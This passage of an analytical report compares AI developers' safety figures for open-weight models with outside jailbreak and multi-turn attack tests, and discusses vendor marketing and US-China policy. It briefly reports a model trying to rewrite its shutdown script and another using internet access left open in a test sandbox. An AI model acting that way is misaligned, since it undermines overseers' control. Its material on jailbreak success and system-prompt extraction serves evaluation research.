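| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 17.1% | 30.4% | 57.3% |
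| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 3.6% | 26.2% | 21.9% |
| o1 | 9.0% | 50.4% | 12.1% | 79.8% |

The filter made R1 look safer under jailbreaks than on ordinary questions, because it blocked most of the jailbreaks. Only 12.7% of the jailbreak prompts got an answer, and about a third of those answers were unsafe. DeepSeek attached its jailbreaks only to risky questions, so this test doesn't show how often the filter would block a harmless message that resembles a jailbreak.

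DeepSeek's figures for the weights alone broadly agree with the outside tests. Marjanović and colleagues found that 30% of R1's answers to direct requests were harmful, close to DeepSeek's 25.2%. Under jailbreaks, they found 72.5% and Zhou and colleagues found 73.93%, both lower than DeepSeek's 85.9%. Cisco found 100%, but its program kept searching for a jailbreak for each request, while DeepSeek picked its templates at random. The jailbreaks may not account for the whole rise from 25.2% to 85.9%, because DeepSeek also changed the judge's instructions for the jailbreak test to make it check more closely for signs of manipulation.

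DeepSeek's conclusions about R1 are more favourable than its figures support. It rated the model's own safety as moderate and comparable to GPT-4o's. The two differ by only about three points on ordinary questions, but under jailbreaks R1's unsafe rate was almost three times GPT-4o's. DeepSeek said open models do worse against jailbreaks because people run them without a filter. Its comparison does favour closed models, since their scores include any filters their makers use. But V3 also ran without a filter, and its unsafe rate was less than half of R1's, so much of the weakness must lie in R1 itself.

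DeepSeek also wrote that R1 did "exceptionally well" on questions about illegal behaviour. R1 gave unsafe answers to 6.6% of these with the filter, its best result in any category, and to 28.9% without it, the highest rate of any model in the comparison. The praise therefore applies to DeepSeek's service, which includes the filter, and would mislead someone who downloaded the weights alone.

### DeepSeek's HarmBench score

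DeepSeek also reported scores on six public safety tests. It ran two of them itself, including HarmBench, and took the results of the other four from HELM. It gave separate scores with and without the filter only for HarmBench, where R1 answered 89.3% of the requests safely with the filter and 35.0% without it. DeepSeek attributed the low score to copyright, because R1 would write out song lyrics when asked, and said R1 was consistently strong in other areas.

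Copyright can explain only part of it. If DeepSeek used all 400 text requests, a safe rate of 35% means R1 failed about 260. Even if it failed all 100 copyright requests, it would still have failed at least 160 of the other 300, or 53%.

R1's written-out reasoning seems to matter more. Hiding it raises the score without the filter from 35.0% to 58.0%. The same calculation then gives at least 68 failures among the 300 other requests (23%), much closer to what DeepSeek found on its own questions. Zhou and colleagues had also found R1's reasoning less safe than its answers. Anyone who runs the weights can read the reasoning, so the lower score is more relevant to them.

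DeepSeek replaced HarmBench's original judge with GPT-4o because it found the original unreliable. The change may well have improved the verdicts, but it means DeepSeek's HarmBench scores are not directly comparable with scores from the original judge.

### OpenAI's figures for gpt-oss

OpenAI published two open-weight models in August 2025, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. Three months later, Chang and colleagues at Cisco tested gpt-oss-20b. They wrote that their results "aligned closely with OpenAI's own evaluations", and cited the jailbreak scores in OpenAI's model card, which range from 0.960 to 0.982.

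Cisco describes these scores as refusals, but OpenAI defines them in the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) as the share of outputs that were not unsafe under its policies, so harmless answers count as well as refusals. Subtracting each score from 1 gives the rate of unsafe answers, which can be compared with Cisco's figures.

| Test of gpt-oss-20b | What the model received | Rate of unsafe answers or successful attacks |
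|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, standard test | Requests for forbidden content | 0% to 5.3%, depending on the category |
| OpenAI, jailbreak test | The same kind of request with a known jailbreak added | 1.8% to 4.0% |
| OpenAI, production benchmarks | Long conversations that resemble real use | 4.9% to 34.4% |
| Cisco, single-turn | Separate messages, including jailbreaks | 6.35% |
| Cisco, multi-turn | Conversations with an attacker that adapts | 39.66% |

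Cisco's claim that its results agree with OpenAI's is reasonable for single messages. Cisco measured a failure rate of 6.35% (65 of 1,024), with a 95% interval of about 5% to 8%. That is somewhat above OpenAI's range, but Cisco used different prompts and a different judge, and the model usually resisted a single message in both tests.

Cisco's multi-turn rate is about ten times OpenAI's worst jailbreak figure. This does not make OpenAI's figures wrong, because OpenAI tested known jailbreaks added to existing requests, while Cisco's attacker could change its approach after each reply. OpenAI claimed only that the models were relatively robust to known jailbreaks.

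The production benchmarks in OpenAI's model card would have given Cisco a better comparison. OpenAI describes them as "highly multi-turn" and harder than its standard test. In these conversations, gpt-oss-20b gave unsafe output 34.4% of the time on nonviolent illegal activity and 25.6% on violent illegal activity. The unweighted average over all 11 categories is about 15%. OpenAI doesn't describe these conversations as jailbreaks, so the results can't confirm Cisco's 39.66%. But they show that OpenAI had already published much higher failure rates in conversations than its jailbreak scores suggest.

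Cisco counted it as a failure if a model revealed its system prompt, and OpenAI's card reports a separate test for this. The 20b model kept its system prompt secret 88.1% of the time, compared with 99.3% for o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model. It resisted attempts to override its system prompt only 63.9% of the time, compared with 91.7% for o4-mini. OpenAI warned that developers might therefore be less able to prevent jailbreaks of gpt-oss by putting instructions in the system prompt. These results are probably more useful than the jailbreak scores to a business that plans to rely on such instructions.

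The judge may account for some of the remaining difference. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024), which introduced the benchmark OpenAI names for its jailbreak test, found that earlier automatic judges greatly overstated how well jailbreaks worked. One reason was that jailbreaks tend to make a model less capable, so its answer may be useless to an attacker even when it complies. Cisco used the old GPT-3.5 Turbo as its judge, which may also have overstated success, though nobody has checked. OpenAI did not use the StrongREJECT judge either. It added known jailbreaks to its own requests and graded the answers against its own policies, so its scores are not comparable with other published StrongREJECT results.

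OpenAI also reported on things that Cisco did not test. It found that gpt-oss-120b stayed below OpenAI's threshold for high capability even after harmful fine-tuning. It also ran its biology tests on other open-weight models, and on most of these tests at least one existing model already scored about as well as gpt-oss-120b. These findings concern what the model can do and what its release adds, so an outside jailbreak rate can neither confirm nor refute them.

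### A releaser that tested conversations

Releasers can run multi-turn tests themselves. The developers of A.X K2, a Korean model, used 224 Korean attack prompts written by their own annotators and collected at a company event. According to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), 78% of these were conversations that built up to a harmful aim, with a median of six messages. GPT-5 judged every model's answers under the same rules.

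| Model | Attack success rate, reasoning off | Attack success rate, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| A.X K2 | 12.1% | 33.9% |
| A.X K1 (its predecessor) | 59.4% | 65.2% |
| Qwen3.5 | 21.9% | 21.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 66.1% | 40.6% |

Switching on reasoning nearly tripled A.X K2's rate and moved it out of first place, but made GLM-5.1 considerably safer. A.X K2's releaser could have claimed the safest model of the four by publishing only the result with reasoning off. It published both results, which was candid and gives businesses a practical reason to test the setting they will use.

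The test still favours A.X K2 in one respect, because its developers wrote the prompts and may have trained the model against similar ones. A rival's test of the same four models would show whether A.X K2 still leads.

### What other releasers claimed

Other releasers published much less, at least by Cisco's account. Chang and colleagues reviewed the technical reports and model cards for the eight models they tested and quote only a phrase or two from each.

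Meta took the clearest position, telling developers that they are "in the driver seat to tailor safety for their use case". Cisco takes this to mean that Meta expects whoever builds on Llama to add filters and other protection. There is a good case for this approach, since a children's tutor and a tool for security researchers should not refuse the same requests. But it works only if developers know they are responsible for adding protection and do so. Judging Meta by its own position would mean testing Llama with the kind of protection Meta recommends. Protect AI's test of Llama 4 came close to that, and Meta's filter blocked about two thirds of the attack prompts.

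Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI also described steps to make malicious fine-tuning less likely. These steps are aimed at people who retrain the weights, so a high jailbreak rate in conversation, such as Llama 3.3's in Cisco's test, is not evidence that the steps failed.

Mistral stated that Large-2 "does not have any moderation mechanisms". This is a short but fairly plain warning to buyers, so Chang and colleagues give it too little credit when they list Mistral among the companies that did not acknowledge safety or security in their technical reports. Mistral Large-2 later had the highest multi-turn attack success rate of the eight models tested.

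Cisco groups Alibaba with Meta as a company that leaves safety to developers, although it found no discussion of safety in Alibaba's report on Qwen3. Cisco reads too much into this omission. Meta told developers what it expected of them, while developers reading Alibaba's report might just as easily assume that the company had taken care of safety.

Google described "rigorous safety protocols" for Gemma 3 and said the risk from misuse was low. The claim about risk is hard to test with an attack success rate, because a jailbreak can work on a model that is too weak to help a criminal much. This may be true of the version Cisco tested, which has 1 billion parameters.

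Zhipu reported that GLM-4.5 did well in some safety benchmark categories and had "room for improvement" in others. Cisco tested the smaller GLM-4.5-Air, which failed on 7.42% of single messages and about half of multi-turn attacks. Zhipu's description is loose enough to fit these results and many others.

Cisco based its remark that DeepSeek did not acknowledge safety on one document, the 2024 technical report for V3. But DeepSeek had published a safety report on R1, which also included figures for V3, two months before Cisco published its comparison in November 2025. Cisco's remark therefore poorly describes what the company had disclosed by then.

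FAR.AI's jailbreak results do not contradict Moonshot's claim about Kimi K3.1 Pro, because the claim was about whether the model can carry out cyberattacks, not whether it refuses to.

### Why the figures differ

Most of the gaps between releasers and outsiders have one of four explanations.

| Explanation | Model | What the releaser reported | What outsiders found |
|---|---|---|---|
| The releaser made no claim | Qwen3-32B | No discussion of safety | 86.18% multi-turn attack success rate (Cisco) |
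| The claim is about the service, not the weights | DeepSeek-R1 | 4.3% unsafe answers under jailbreaks, with the filter | 72.5% and 73.93% harmful answers under jailbreaks, without it (two academic teams) |
| The releaser used a weaker attack | gpt-oss-20b | 1.8% to 4.0% unsafe answers with known jailbreaks | 39.66% multi-turn attack success rate (Cisco) |
| The results may really conflict | DeepSeek V3 | 36.4% unsafe answers under jailbreaks, without the filter | 66% to nearly 100% (three academic teams) |

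If a releaser made no claim, an outside test can't show that the releaser was wrong, but the test may be the only information a buyer has. If the releaser's claim is about a service, a reader can look for a figure for the weights alone. DeepSeek published one for R1, and it agrees reasonably well with the outside results.

A weaker attack by the releaser is harder to spot, because a reader has to know what both the releaser and the outside testers did. A releaser may choose a weaker attack in good faith, because known jailbreaks are a sensible minimum test and the results are easy to compare between versions. OpenAI wrote that its recent models do so well on its standard test of forbidden requests that the test no longer measures progress, and that it planned to stop publishing it. A score against known jailbreaks is misleading when someone quotes it as if it covered an attacker who adapts.

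Findings would contradict each other only if two teams tested the same weights with similar requests, attacks and judges, and still got clearly different results. The closest case is DeepSeek's figure for V3, 36.4%, which is far below what any of the three academic teams found.

This can't be because the jailbreaks were weak in general, since the same set got unsafe answers from R1 85.9% of the time. V3 may just have been good at resisting the types of template that DeepSeek collected. DeepSeek also used its own questions, and many of them are milder than requests for help with a crime, covering subjects such as marriage and professional ethics. Someone could settle the matter by running DeepSeek's jailbreaks and one of the academic sets on the same copy of V3, with the same judge for both.

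The results for individual languages may also conflict. DeepSeek translated its questions into 50 languages and gave each model 5 points for a safe answer, 4 for a refusal and none for an unsafe answer. Without the filter, R1 earned 74.2% of the possible points overall and at least 60% in every language, and DeepSeek concluded that it had no obvious weakness in any language. However, Ying and colleagues found that 62% of R1's English answers were unsafe, a rate that would earn at most 38% under DeepSeek's scoring.

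Such a high rate in English is also inconsistent with DeepSeek's main test. Half of its 1,120 questions were in English, so even if R1 had answered every Chinese question safely, the overall unsafe rate of 25.2% would mean an English rate of 50.4%. The true figure was presumably much lower. But Ying's team wrote its own questions, and R1 may have handled those worse in English for reasons that DeepSeek's questions didn't reveal. The two teams disagree about how safe R1 is in English, but their tests differ too much to show that either made a mistake.

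### How releasers responded

Releasers have seldom answered outside tests in public. When Fortune asked DeepSeek about Cisco's R1 test in February 2025, the company did not immediately respond. But in the safety report that September, DeepSeek acknowledged that jailbreaks could get dangerous content from R1 and that people could remove the model's protections by fine-tuning. It recommended that anyone offering R1 as a service add a filter like its own, and published the instructions V3 follows when reviewing a conversation.

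Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at Hugging Face who reviewed the Nature paper, welcomed the precedent. He told Scientific American that unless companies share much of this process, it is very hard to judge whether their models pose risks. Peer review has an advantage over a critical blog post because a company that wants its paper published has to answer the reviewers.

DeepSeek went further in its risk policy of December 2026, which requires separate approval for a model's online service and for its weights. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that DeepSeek must now run tests without its service's filters on every model it plans to release as open weights. This requirement addresses the problem that the R1 figures exposed.

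The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In each area DeepSeek assigns the model to one of three tiers, and ChinaTechNews describes the conditions for publishing the weights.

| Tier | How capable the model is in that area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Weaker than the best open-weight model | Standard procedures |
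| L2 | At least as strong as the best open-weight model, but behind the leading closed ones | Analysis against DeepSeek's red lines, measures to reduce the risk, consideration of a release in stages, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At least as strong as the leading closed models | Committee approval, and a documented safety margin below the red lines |

If DeepSeek judges the remaining risk unacceptable, it can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous abilities, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026). The company evaluates what a model can do, what it tends to do and how well the safeguards work. It measures tendencies separately because a model may be able to deceive people without being inclined to, 刘 (2026) explains in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

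DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members from management and from teams including safety, legal affairs and product, and it can invite outside experts. DeepSeek also requires model evaluators to be organisationally independent of the people who manage the model's release. Still, most of the committee's members seem to be DeepSeek employees, and 刘 cautions that it is not yet clear whether companies will keep their safety promises when these conflict with commercial interests.

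A bad jailbreak result would not by itself move a model into a higher tier, because the tiers depend on capability. Concordia AI had recently found DeepSeek V4 Pro easy to jailbreak but weaker than the best open-weight models in all the areas it studied. If DeepSeek reached the same conclusion under its new policy, V4 Pro would fall into L1, and the company could release it under standard procedures. Many subjects in the quick tests, such as harassment and copyright, also fall outside the policy's four areas.

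There is no evidence that Concordia AI's test prompted the policy. ChinaTechNews notes that the policy appeared about a week after Concordia AI reported that V4 Pro had tried to rewrite its shutdown script, but a week is very little time to write a 12-page policy and set up a committee. Concordia AI's influence on the content is better documented, since the policy refers to red-line categories from a framework that Concordia AI wrote with the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

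DeepSeek must state in its future model cards which risks it evaluated and why it published the weights. The company has not committed to publishing the full analysis of the safety margin for its most capable models. Outsiders could check its reasoning much more easily if it also published the results for the weights alone, as it did for R1.

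## How are the results used in marketing and in the rivalry between the United States and China?

Many of the companies that test open-weight models after release sell protection against the failures they find, so they benefit when a model looks unsafe, whereas whoever released it benefits when it looks safe. Politicians and rival AI developers also cite outside tests, mostly to argue about Chinese models. These interests influence which results people publish and repeat, and what they claim the results prove, though they don't make a measurement wrong.

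### Selling protection

In the summary of its R1 test, Cisco stressed "the importance of enterprises using third-party guardrails", which are filters and other checks that an outside company puts around a model. Cisco sells such guardrails, and in its post it twice compares the test method with the one in AI Defense, its own security product. In the comments, one reader thanked the company for a "real life demo on Cisco AI solution", and another suspected a corporate agenda against DeepSeek.

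Cisco's comparison of eight open-weight models in November 2025 was more explicit. Chang and colleagues wrote in the abstract that they wanted to inform readers about the risks and "the value of professional AI security solutions", and repeated the phrase in the disclaimer. They also recommended 15 best practices. Two involve third-party guardrails, but most of the others, such as writing a stricter system prompt, limiting the model's uses, and keeping logs, need no special product.

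Chang and colleagues did not report how much any guardrail would have lowered the attack success rates, so their results show that the models need protection but not that a commercial product provides it. Other tests provide evidence that filters, including free ones, help. In Protect AI's test of Llama 4, for example, Meta's free filter blocked about two thirds of the attack prompts.

Other vendors also connect their findings to what they sell. *DeepSeek Failed Every Single Security Test, Researchers Found* (Tangermann) quotes the head of the security company Adversa AI, which had also jailbroken R1: "If you're not continuously red-teaming your AI, you're already compromised." Vendors can evidently use good results as a sales argument too. *The Chinese AI Surge* (Kerravala, 2025) reported Holistic AI's comparison of Chinese and American models, in which MiniMax M2, a Chinese model, resisted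 every jailbreak. Kerravala, an industry analyst who had talked to the Holistic AI team, ended by recommending the company's governance platform to businesses that want to use open models.

### How a commercial interest could affect a test

Vendors choose which models to test. Cisco said it chose R1 because the model had dominated the previous week's headlines and few people had discussed its security. The choice was sensible, since many businesses were about to try R1, but a post about R1 would also attract the most readers at that time. Llama 3.1, which Meta had released six months earlier, failed almost as often in the same test, yet Cisco mentioned it only for comparison.

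A vendor also picks the attack and the scoring rule. It would prefer a program that keeps searching for a jailbreak, and a rule that counts the attack as successful if any attempt works, whether it wants an alarming figure or wants to know what a persistent attacker could do. Readers can therefore infer little about the vendor's motive from that choice.

Selective publication is harder to detect. Suppose a firm tests ten models, each with a true failure rate of 50%, on 50 random requests per model. By chance, the highest measured failure rate would average about 61%. If the firm published only that result, the figure would be accurate but misleading. Firms that regularly publish a full ranking, as F5 does every month, have less opportunity to select results this way.

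People with no security product to sell found the same weakness in R1, which is the best reply to these suspicions. Two academic teams found that jailbreaks worked on it most of the time. DeepSeek itself reported that they worked even more often on the model without its filter, although it had good reason to want a low rate.

Vendors have also published poor results for American models, including GPT-4o in Cisco's R1 test and xAI's Grok 4.3, the lowest-scoring flagship in F5's July 2026 ranking. This is good evidence that these firms don't favour American companies. They still have a commercial interest, because a firm that sells guardrails for every model can gain from bad results for any of them.

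Other groups have checked the finding that R1 was easy to jailbreak, but the R1 tests do not show which product a business should buy. A vendor's commercial interest is therefore a better reason to doubt its advice than to doubt its measurements. A buyer could compare the options by running the same attacks on a model with no filter, with a free filter and with the vendor's product, then sending harmless requests to see how many each filter blocks.

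### Headlines and full results

Most press coverage of Cisco's test focused on R1's 100% result. Fortune ran Dyos's article under a headline about a "100% attack success rate" against a "Chinese AI startup". The only other model in the article was o1-preview, with 26%, so readers did not learn from it that another American model had done almost as badly as R1.

Other outlets did report Llama 3.1's result. Gizmodo's *DeepSeek Gets an ‘F’ in Safety From Researchers* gives the 96% for Llama 3.1 in its third paragraph, and Tangermann wrote near the end of his article that Llama "flunked almost as badly". People who read only the headlines would have thought that DeepSeek was the exception. A headline about the full results could have said that two open-weight models, one Chinese and one American, failed on nearly every request. Cisco was partly responsible for the emphasis on DeepSeek, since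 it had written that R1 contrasted "starkly" with other leading models.

Several of these articles also covered separate complaints about DeepSeek alongside the jailbreaks. Tangermann mentioned that the security company Wiz had found an unprotected DeepSeek database containing chat histories. Gizmodo mentioned worries about user data on Chinese servers and the model's evasive answers about Tiananmen Square. Weak refusals affect both people who use DeepSeek's app and businesses that run the weights on their own computers, but an exposed database is a serious problem for the app's users and not for those businesses.

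Selective headlines can also make Chinese models look good. According to the headline of Kerravala's article, one Chinese model matched or beat Claude and GPT in safety tests. This was true of MiniMax M2, but in the same comparison Alibaba's QwQ-32B resisted only 32% of jailbreaks. Kerravala also listed DeepSeek R1 among the models tested, but the scores he gave were for DeepSeek V3.2-Exp.

The Chinese model Kimi K3 used internet access that a misconfigured test environment had left open. Headlines in August 2026, such as the OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox*, presented this as a dramatic breakout.

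### Refusal tests and export controls

AI companies have used tests of their competitors to influence American policy. Anthropic (2025), which makes the Claude models, told the White House in March 2025 that R1 had answered most of its questions about biological weapons, even when the wording was clearly malicious. Anthropic used this to argue that the government should be able to quickly test any powerful new model, "foreign or domestic". In the next part of its submission, it asked for stricter export controls on AI chips, including the H20, which Nvidia sold to China.

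OpenAI also wrote to the White House, but about political and economic threats. It warned that the Chinese government could compel DeepSeek to cause harm, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic raise alarm over China's Deepseek*. The Decoder also noted that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic discussed how freely available models might threaten its business of selling access to closed ones.

In June 2025, Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, testified to the House of Representatives' committee on China. He said that DeepSeek's systems had the same risks as American ones "but without the interventions" that Anthropic and others use to reduce them. In a written question after the testimony, a committee member stated that American models like Claude "consistently refuse" the kind of request that DeepSeek's R1 answers.

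The figures in Clark's reply showed a smaller difference. Anthropic had put 24 expert-level questions about biological weapons to R1-0528, the updated R1, and to two Claude 4 models. Clark (2025), in *Questions for the Record*, gave these results:

| Model | Questions refused | Share refused |
|---|---|---|
| R1-0528 | 4 of 24 | 17% |
| First Claude 4 model | 13 of 24 | 54% |
| Second Claude 4 model | 12 of 24 | 50% |

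Claude refused about three times as often as R1-0528 but still answered roughly half of the questions. The difference is probably real, because two models equally likely to refuse would show a gap at least as large as 12 refusals to 4 only about 3% of the time. However, Anthropic ran the comparison itself and did not include the questions or answers in its reply, so readers cannot judge whether a good model should have refused every question.

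Clark also told the committee that the R1 models had no capabilities that would create materially new national security risks. But he urged Congress to keep DeepSeek from getting the computing power it would need to overtake American developers. A refusal rate alone doesn't support that recommendation, because having fewer chips would not make DeepSeek's models refuse more harmful requests. The recommendation also depends on the claim that a model with weak refusals becomes dangerous once it is capable enough, so slowing its developer reduces the danger.

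That step is plausible, but it applies equally to any very capable open-weight model, since people can remove refusals from American ones too. The case for limiting only China's chips therefore depends on other reasons, such as military competition. Anthropic's request for more government testing follows more directly from its results.

### Private tests in Congress

Members of Congress have cited private research on DeepSeek several times, though much of it had nothing to do with jailbreaks. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *DeepSeek Unmasked* (April 2025) called the company a "profound threat" to national security. According to Claims Journal's *DeepSeek Poses ‘Profound’ Security Threat, US House Panel Claims* (2025), the committee cited research by Feroot Security, which found that DeepSeek collects extensive user data and sends it through infrastructure connected to China Mobile,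 a telecoms company banned from the American market. The committee also cited testimony from OpenAI that DeepSeek had probably trained its model on American models' outputs without permission.

In a letter that Senator Young's office (2025) published in August, seven senators wrote that R1 produced potentially harmful content at higher rates than comparable American models, citing a Wall Street Journal article. They described how a reporter had got R1 to help with a bioweapon attack and a campaign encouraging self-harm. This example shows that R1 could produce harmful content, but not how often it did. The senators asked the Commerce Department to look for hidden weaknesses in Chinese models and to find out whether any were sending American data to China's military.

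In January 2026, the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, went further and asked for rules on Chinese models. His letter (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2026) relied on a test by the security company CrowdStrike, which had downloaded the full R1 and asked it to write software. R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when a request mentioned a subject that the Chinese Communist Party probably considers sensitive.

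This result is more relevant to American businesses than a jailbreak rate, because a programmer could receive unsafe code without trying to misuse the model. But "up to 50%" is the largest relative increase, which could be a rise from 20% to 30% or from 2% to 3%, and Moolenaar did not give the underlying rates. CrowdStrike could not determine why R1 behaved this way. Moolenaar asked for rules covering models from Alibaba and Tencent as well as DeepSeek, but he cited no comparable test of Alibaba's or Tencent's models.

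In November 2026, his committee and another published a joint report on American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. Smalley (2026) writes in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the report focused on Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which owns the coding platform Cursor. The chairmen compared the models with Huawei and ZTE network equipment, which American carriers kept buying because it worked and was cheaper, and which later cost billions to remove.

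The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and its partner also found that Chinese models can behave differently in ways that "ordinary evaluations may not detect". The concern about deliberately hidden behaviour is reasonable, but it makes the case against Chinese models hard to refute with test results, because people making that case can cite a bad score as evidence of danger and dismiss a good one as incomplete. The same concern applies to models from any country when outsiders cannot inspect how they were trained.

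### Restrictions on DeepSeek and on Anthropic

In October 2026, the US Department of Homeland Security told civilian federal agencies to remove DeepSeek's products. In *DeepSeek fires back at U.S. federal agency ban*, Chan (2026) reports that officials cited "multiple threat vectors", including servers in China and the chance that China could obtain sensitive data. These concerns are about where data goes, which jailbreak rates don't measure.

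The ban also covers other companies' products developed using DeepSeek, according to SecurityWeek's *China Defends DeepSeek After US Ban of Its AI From Government Systems* (2026). The objection to Chinese servers is weaker for these products because a supplier can run the weights entirely on American computers. Officials would need a different reason to exclude them, such as CrowdStrike's finding about unsafe code.

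Private businesses may avoid Chinese models even where the law allows them. Experts expected the DeepSeek ban to influence software firms and cloud providers, according to The Star's *Washington’s DeepSeek ban may deter US firms from adopting Chinese AI models* (2026). Before the ban, The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models* described plans to discourage companies through purchasing rules, threats of sanctions and public warnings about security flaws. Dean W. Ball, an OpenAI strategist, had predicted that the government would create "enough regulatory risk that every regulated enterprise backs off". Alarming test results would help such a campaign even if they fell short of the evidence needed for a formal ban.

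Private jailbreak findings can also lead to restrictions on American models. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its closed Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says that, according to public reports, an American company had told senior officials about a way around the models' safeguards that gave access to strong hacking abilities, including finding unknown software flaws.

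Anthropic could not immediately tell which users were foreign, so it had to switch both models off for everyone. Lawmakers later complained that the administration had not disclosed its security concern and had negotiated with Anthropic behind closed doors for 18 days. In a letter quoted by CyberScoop, they wrote that the concern was "later described as a narrow jailbreak finding". They accepted that the concern may have been real but objected to the secrecy.

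The American government acted faster and more severely over one jailbreak of Anthropic's models than it had over Cisco's finding of a 100% attack success rate for R1. One likely reason is that the Anthropic models could do much more damage once someone had bypassed their safeguards. Officials could also order Anthropic to restrict access, while nobody could recall the copies of R1 that people had already downloaded.

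### How China has responded

Chinese officials have mainly rejected the accusations about security and trade and have not disputed particular jailbreak rates. When a US official claimed in June 2025 that DeepSeek was helping China's military, a Chinese defence ministry spokesman called the claim "slander and smear" (Jiang, 2025, *China refutes report linking AI firm to military use*). The seven senators repeated it in their letter five weeks later.

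After the October 2026 ban, China's foreign ministry accused the United States of stretching the concept of national security and politicising technology. *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the commerce ministry called the ban discriminatory and promised to respond if it caused substantive harm to China's interests. In the state-run Beijing Review, *As Washington restricts Chinese AI technology* (Li, 2026) argued that American start-ups would bear the cost.

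The dispute over Kimi K3 was mostly about whether Moonshot had copied American technology. American officials accused the company of training K3 on outputs from Anthropic's Fable 5, which Moonshot denied. China's commerce ministry rejected the accusation and argued that developers in both countries commonly train models on others' outputs, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. Neither the accusation nor the reply concerned K3's safety. The American and British governments had already examined K3's hacking ability in July and found it well below that of the leading American models (UK AISI / CAISI (2026)).

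Companies and researchers have sometimes engaged with the evidence more directly. DeepSeek acknowledged in its safety report on R1 that the model was vulnerable without its filter. Moonshot declined to comment on the August 2026 test of K3, according to 凤凰网's *Kimi K3“越狱”，跑到GitHub“抄答案”！是失控还是测试有漏洞？* (2026). In the same article, Wang Tiezhen, who used to lead Hugging Face's work with Asia-Pacific developers, said K3 had shown no attacking behaviour in that test. But he also recommended that regulators and independent testers audit models before the models become better at attacks.

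### Does national origin explain the scores?

The 2025 government evaluation of DeepSeek is the clearest case of officials using test results to make a claim about countries. CAISI found that agents running DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than those running American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from their task, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). In NIST's announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the results made clear that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted".

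CAISI's results support a claim about DeepSeek, but not about Chinese or foreign AI in general, because all the Chinese models it tested came from DeepSeek. The four American models came from OpenAI and Anthropic. CAISI did not include Llama, the American model that had done almost as badly as R1 in Cisco's test.

A fairer comparison would use open-weight models from both countries. Three studies offer one, and a lower figure is safer in each.

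| Test | What the figure counts | American open-weight models | Chinese open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco's R1 test | Requests with a successful jailbreak | Llama 3.1: 96% | R1: 100% |
| Chang and colleagues, single-turn | Messages that led to a failure | Four models: 6% to 17% | Three models: 7% to 18% |
| Chang and colleagues, multi-turn | Successful multi-turn attacks | Four models: 26% to 87% | Three models: 48% to 86% |
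| Ubicloud, adaptive attacker | Attack ideas that worked, for harmful requests and jailbreaks | Nemotron 3 Ultra: 10 of 24 | Kimi K2.6: 11 of 24; DeepSeek V4 Pro: 18 of 24 |

The two countries' ranges overlap almost completely in both of Chang and colleagues' tests. In the multi-turn test, a French model, Mistral Large-2, had the highest rate, followed by Meta's Llama 3.3. In Ubicloud's study, Nvidia's Nemotron did about as well as Kimi, and only DeepSeek was clearly worse.

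The averages favour the American models. In Chang and colleagues' multi-turn test, the three Chinese models averaged 71% and the four American ones 52%. But seven models are too few to show that nationality matters. Of the 35 ways to choose three models from the seven, 7 give an average of at least 71%, so the Chinese models would look at least this bad one time in five even if nationality had nothing to do with the scores. Leaving out Gemma, a tiny model whose low rate may partly reflect its limited ability, cuts the gap from 20 points to 11. For single messages, the averages were almost equal, at 13% and 11%.

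Chinese models also differ widely from one another. In Holistic AI's comparison, they resisted anywhere from 32% to 100% of jailbreaks, and two Alibaba models of the same size were 52 percentage points apart. A buyer could have predicted very little about a model's score from knowing only that it was Chinese.

Chinese models often look worse partly because testers compare them with closed American ones. Hall, in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, cites a Mozilla report that seven of the ten most-used models on the AI marketplace OpenRouter in August 2026 were Chinese and open-weight. The leading American companies mostly keep their best models closed. A tester who picks the best-known models from each country will therefore usually compare open Chinese models with closed American ones. Both American models in Holistic AI's table were closed and all five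 Chinese models were open, so that test cannot separate the effect of origin from that of openness.

Filters can make an even larger difference. DeepSeek's filter reduced R1's rate of unsafe answers under jailbreaks from 85.9% to 4.3%. When testers leave the filters on for American services but run Chinese weights without any, some of the apparent national difference comes from the filters. Hall quotes Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at Hugging Face, as saying that safety "increasingly depends on the whole system around a model".

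Chang and colleagues explained their results by another possible cause, the priorities of the organization that released the model. This explanation is unproven, but it fits the similar results for Llama and Qwen better than the organization's nationality does.

National origin may still affect priorities. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* notes that a developer must satisfy China's internet regulator that a model meets strict content rules before offering it to the public there. This gives Chinese companies a strong reason to work on political answers, where the evidence of a national pattern is also better. CAISI found that DeepSeek's models gave four times as many inaccurate and misleading answers as American ones on a set of politically sensitive questions. Gizmodo made the fair criticism that DeepSeek had taught its model to avoid such questions but not to withhold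 harmful material.

Political rules do not necessarily make Chinese models easier to jailbreak. A company could train a model well both to follow those rules and to refuse harmful requests, and MiniMax M2's results suggest that a Chinese company can train a model to refuse strongly. To isolate the effect of country of origin, testers would need to run the same attacks, without filters, on many open-weight models from each country that are similar in size, ability and age.

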